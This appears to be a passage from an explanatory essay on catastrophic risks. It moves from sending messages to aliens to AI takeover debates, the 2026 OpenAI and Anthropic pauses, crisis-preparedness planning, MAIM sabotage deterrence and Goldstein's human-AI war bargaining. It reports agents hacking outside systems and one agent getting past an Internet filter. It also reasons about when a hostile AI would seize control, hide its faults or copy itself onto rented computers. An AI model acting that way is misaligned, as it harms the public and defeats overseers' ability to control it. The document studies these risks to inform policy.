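People can decide whether to tell an alien civilisation where they are, though not whether to create one. In 2010 Stephen Hawking warned that a visit from aliens might go as badly for humans as Columbus's arrival did for Native Americans. David Brin, an astrophysicist and science fiction writer, objects to a few enthusiasts taking that risk on everyone's behalf. In 2015 he and others signed a statement asking for a worldwide discussion before anyone sent a message.

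Douglas Vakoch is the president of METI International, which promotes sending messages to extraterrestrial civilisations. He thinks it is too late to hide. Radio and radar signals have been leaking from Earth for decades, and he argues that any civilisation able to travel here and harm us could already have detected them. In 2017 his organisation helped send a message to a planet orbiting a star about 12 light years away, so a reply could not arrive before the early 2040s.

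Jacob Haqq-Misra and colleagues compared deliberate messages with these leaks in *The Benefits and Harm of Transmitting into Space* (2013). They found the messages sent so far much harder to detect than Earth's ordinary transmissions, because most were brief and far weaker than military and astronomical radars. They concluded that the benefits of using radio on Earth probably outweigh the danger of discovery. They could not judge whether the same is true of a large, lasting programme of messages, because nobody knows whether contact would be good or bad.

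Vakoch's argument is fairly good, since crossing interstellar space is much harder than building a big antenna. But a civilisation that could detect our radars might not be looking in the right direction when a beam sweeps past, and our broadcasts have not yet reached stars 200 light years away. His argument also makes it less clear why anyone should send a message, if those who could hear it already know about us. Vakoch answers that they may be waiting for a clear sign that we want to talk.

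Hawking assumed in his warning that the aliens would be greedy or careless. Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis argue in *A Game of Stars* (2018) that even peaceful civilisations could end up fighting, because each might fear that the other would attack first, a situation known as a Hobbesian trap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a civilisation loses 10 by striking first, 100 by being struck, and nothing in peace. It can then expect to lose less by striking whenever it thinks the chance of being struck is above 10%. It also knows that the other side may be making the same calculation, which gives it another reason to fear an attack.

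Two civilisations with no common language, waiting decades for each reply, would find it much harder to reassure each other than two countries in the same position, which can send ambassadors. But the trap exists only if one civilisation could destroy another across interstellar space without suffering for it, and nobody knows whether that is possible. Humanity can't threaten anyone at that distance today, although aliens who received our message might worry about what we could do by the time they answered.

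Banning deliberate messages to extraterrestrials would mean giving up far less than halting AI. The ban would mainly affect a few astronomers, while Scher and colleagues want governments to give up one of the most valuable technologies in the world. Someone unsure about both dangers could therefore reasonably support the ban and oppose the halt.

### One try or many

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, think people should keep building AI and correct mistakes as they appear. They point out that cars, aircraft and electricity became much safer this way. They say language models did too, and that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

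Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this method works only while an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. Engineers can test their methods only on these weaker systems, but the methods then have to work the first time on an AI that would succeed if it tried to kill everyone.

Barnett and colleagues doubt that the division is so sharp. They compare AI to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that if AI spends years in that middle range, people will see it resist control in some situations and can make corrections. Yudkowsky and Soares reply with a story about people who raise dragons as slaves. Whether the dragons grow quickly or slowly, they will one day be large enough to band together and burn their masters.

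A long middle period would certainly help, but there would still be a first occasion on which an AI could win, and the important question is whether its faults would show before then. Microsoft is a reassuring example partly because its human employees would object to a plan to wipe out humanity and could report it to the police. OpenAI's patches are evidence that developers can fix faults they notice, but weaker evidence about faults that a system has reason to hide.

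A hostile AI might try to seize control before it is likely to succeed. Suppose it had a 10% chance of success this year and would have a 90% chance in three years. If it expected to still be in use by then, it would do better to behave well and wait. But developers often replace their models within months, so it might expect a successor with different aims to take its place. It would then have a reason to try now, and nine times out of ten it would fail and give people a warning. Such a warning is less likely if successors inherit the same aims, since an AI could then leave the attempt to them.

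### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026 after their systems misbehaved. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

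Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during badly configured tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it reported halting outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI then had to stop again. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter meant to block its access to the Internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

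The pauses partly support Barnett and colleagues, because the developers noticed problems, stopped and made changes. But OpenAI learned of the worst incident after the damage was done, and two months later one of its agents escaped its restrictions again. The companies also decided for themselves when it was safe to continue, while competing with each other. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that Anthropic's current policy makes any slowdown depend on verifiable measures by its rivals. The pauses also don't show what would happen with an AI that people couldn't stop, because people caught these systems and could still stop them.

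### Preparing for effects

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments spend less effort on predicting which AI disaster will happen and more on what they would need to be able to do in one. Their example is Britain, where an influenza pandemic topped the official list of risks from 2008 to 2020. The preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading the disease, so they were a poor fit for Covid-19.

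Their method has four steps:

1. Collect varied scenarios. They chose four kinds of crisis: loss of control of AI, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each kind they picked three either-or questions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for scenarios covering every combination of answers.
2. List what a government might need to do. Each entry pairs an action with a target, such as containing an AI model or containing the computers it runs on. They listed 65 of these capabilities.
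3. Rate each capability in each scenario. Raters ask whether it is relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. Choose a decision rule and count the scenarios in which each capability satisfies it. Under the "no-regret" rule, for example, a capability counts if it is relevant, scores at least 2 for effectiveness and scores no more than 2 for side effects.

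The either-or questions are meant to keep planners from preparing repeatedly for the same crisis. Twelve of the 15 scenarios the American government once used for national planning involved terrorism, which distorted its list of capabilities.

Suppose an unreleased AI copied itself onto rented computers. Even without knowing how it escaped, a planner can ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge, and whether anyone had the legal power to make the rental company switch the machines off. If nobody has that power, the government has found a gap that would matter in many escapes.

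The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, so its results are mainly illustrative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most decision rules. If this holds, officials who disagree about how cautious to be could still agree on where to start. But good coordination may be useful in nearly every scenario without being enough to change the course of the crisis. Under a rule that counted only actions able to do that, mobilising institutions qualified in just 4% of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32%.

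The raters thought a government could improvise only one of the 13 capabilities. In some scenarios where people lost control of an AI, as many as 12 were essential. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of being ready, the chance that all were ready would be only about 28% (0.9^12). If each had a 99% chance, it would be about 89%. A government that has prepared most of what it needs may therefore be little safer than one that has prepared nothing.

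This course assumes that an unforeseen attack will have effects somebody has prepared for, and that the government will still be able to respond. An AI that disabled the government's communications could remove several capabilities at once. An AI could also read a published list of gaps and target them. Mengesha and colleagues reply that an adversary could work out the gaps anyway, and that the scenarios come from published sources. Their reply is reasonable, since a government has to look for gaps in order to fill them, but it could keep the ratings secret and publish only the method.

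### Threatening to sabotage rivals

A country that distrusts its rivals' promises could threaten to wreck their AI projects. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If one state made an aggressive bid to control the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper by MIRI researchers, describes escalating measures, from cyberattacks and tampering with models to destroying data centres or chip factories. States might end up in this arrangement without agreeing to it.

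Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM, rivals would act before the AI was finished. They would have to recognise a project that was getting close to superintelligence and be able to stop it, but they wouldn't have to know what a superintelligence could do.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states often couldn't recognise a rival's bid for dominance. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may leave no trace visible to satellites. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials even though its makers faced no threat of attack, and so had less reason to hide their work. A state might miss a real breakthrough, or mistake a new cloud computing service for a bid for dominance and attack it.

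False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose there is a 5% chance in any year that a rival is close to superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would raise the alarm 90% of the time if it was and 10% of the time if it wasn't. An alarm would then be correct only about 32% of the time, and a state that attacked after every alarm would be wrong about twice as often as it was right.

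Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. They want states to reduce the danger by talking, allowing inspections and agreeing on a ladder of responses. Their main red line is "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the red lines are unclear and that nobody could monitor them. It also argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, according to most forecasts, it would take months to years, which would leave time to act.

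Analysts at RAND argue that a state threatened with sabotage may feel it has nothing to lose by carrying on, because it loses its AI programme whether it gives in or is sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against attack would be expensive and would slow it down, and that rivals could go on to stronger measures. So the threat works best if sabotage would leave a state worse off than stopping voluntarily would.

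The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, adds that the threat works only if leaders believe that superintelligence is possible, that their rivals think so too, and that those rivals would risk a war to prevent it. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly guessed that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Mowshowitz also expects sabotage to become harder as AI systems take over more of the work and check it for errors, which would make the threat weakest when the project was closest to success.

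Deterrence and MIRI's halt could lead governments to much the same arrangement. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the fear of sabotage will push states towards inspections and enforceable agreements, and MIRI's draft allows force as a last resort. But MIRI would have governments agree on the arrangement before anyone attacked.

### Making peace worthwhile

If an AI with conflicting aims already existed, people might be able to bargain with it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model from the study of war to ask when bargaining would succeed. He starts from the fact that fighting destroys things both sides want. Suppose humans and an AI are competing for resources worth 100, each has a 50% chance of winning a war, and the war would destroy 20. Each side can expect 40 from fighting, so both would prefer any division that gave each more than 40.

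But the AI and the humans have to agree on the odds of winning a war. If the AI thinks it has an 80% chance, it expects 64 from war, and if the humans think they have a 70% chance, they expect 56. Those expectations add up to 120, so no division of 100 can satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely with AI. Its abilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and many people may assume that a machine can never be more than an obedient servant. So uncertainty about the AI's abilities can cause a war that neither side would want if it knew the truth. The AI might not be able to remove this uncertainty safely, because proving its strength could persuade people to shut it down.

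Even perfect information might not be enough if the AI is becoming stronger. Suppose its chance of winning is 30% this year and will be 90% next year. There are resources worth 100 to divide each year, and a war now would destroy a fifth of the total and settle the matter for both years:

- If humans fight now, they can expect 70% of 160, or 112.
- If they make peace, the AI might let them have all 100 this year. But next year they could expect only 8 from a war, so the AI would have little reason to offer them more than that. Their total would be 108.

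The humans therefore do better by attacking immediately, even though the AI has offered them everything it can this year. If the AI could commit to giving them 20 next year, they would get 120 and the AI would get 80, and both would do better than by fighting. But nobody could make a much stronger AI keep that promise. Off-switches cause a similar problem, because an AI that accepts one as part of a bargain becomes less able to enforce the rest of it.

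Goldstein also worries that a war with AI would be hard to limit. Human enemies sometimes spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. An AI may have no civilians or territory, and its data centres may be in human towns.

His remedies include better tests of AI abilities, a cap on how fast those abilities grow, and rights to own property and make contracts, so that AI systems would have something to lose from war. He also suggests giving them a territory, such as Antarctica. Some of these measures could work against each other. An AI that owned property could buy more computers, which would speed up the shift in power that the cap was meant to prevent. Trade may still be worth the risk if people can limit what the AI buys.

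Goldstein limits his argument to AI systems about as powerful as humanity. He accepts that his bargaining model doesn't apply to a dramatically stronger AI, just as it doesn't apply to people who step on anthills. Such an AI would have little to gain by bargaining instead of fighting. If it had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of the resources, it could expect about 98 out of 100 from fighting. Humans could expect about 1 from fighting and at most about 2 from bargaining.
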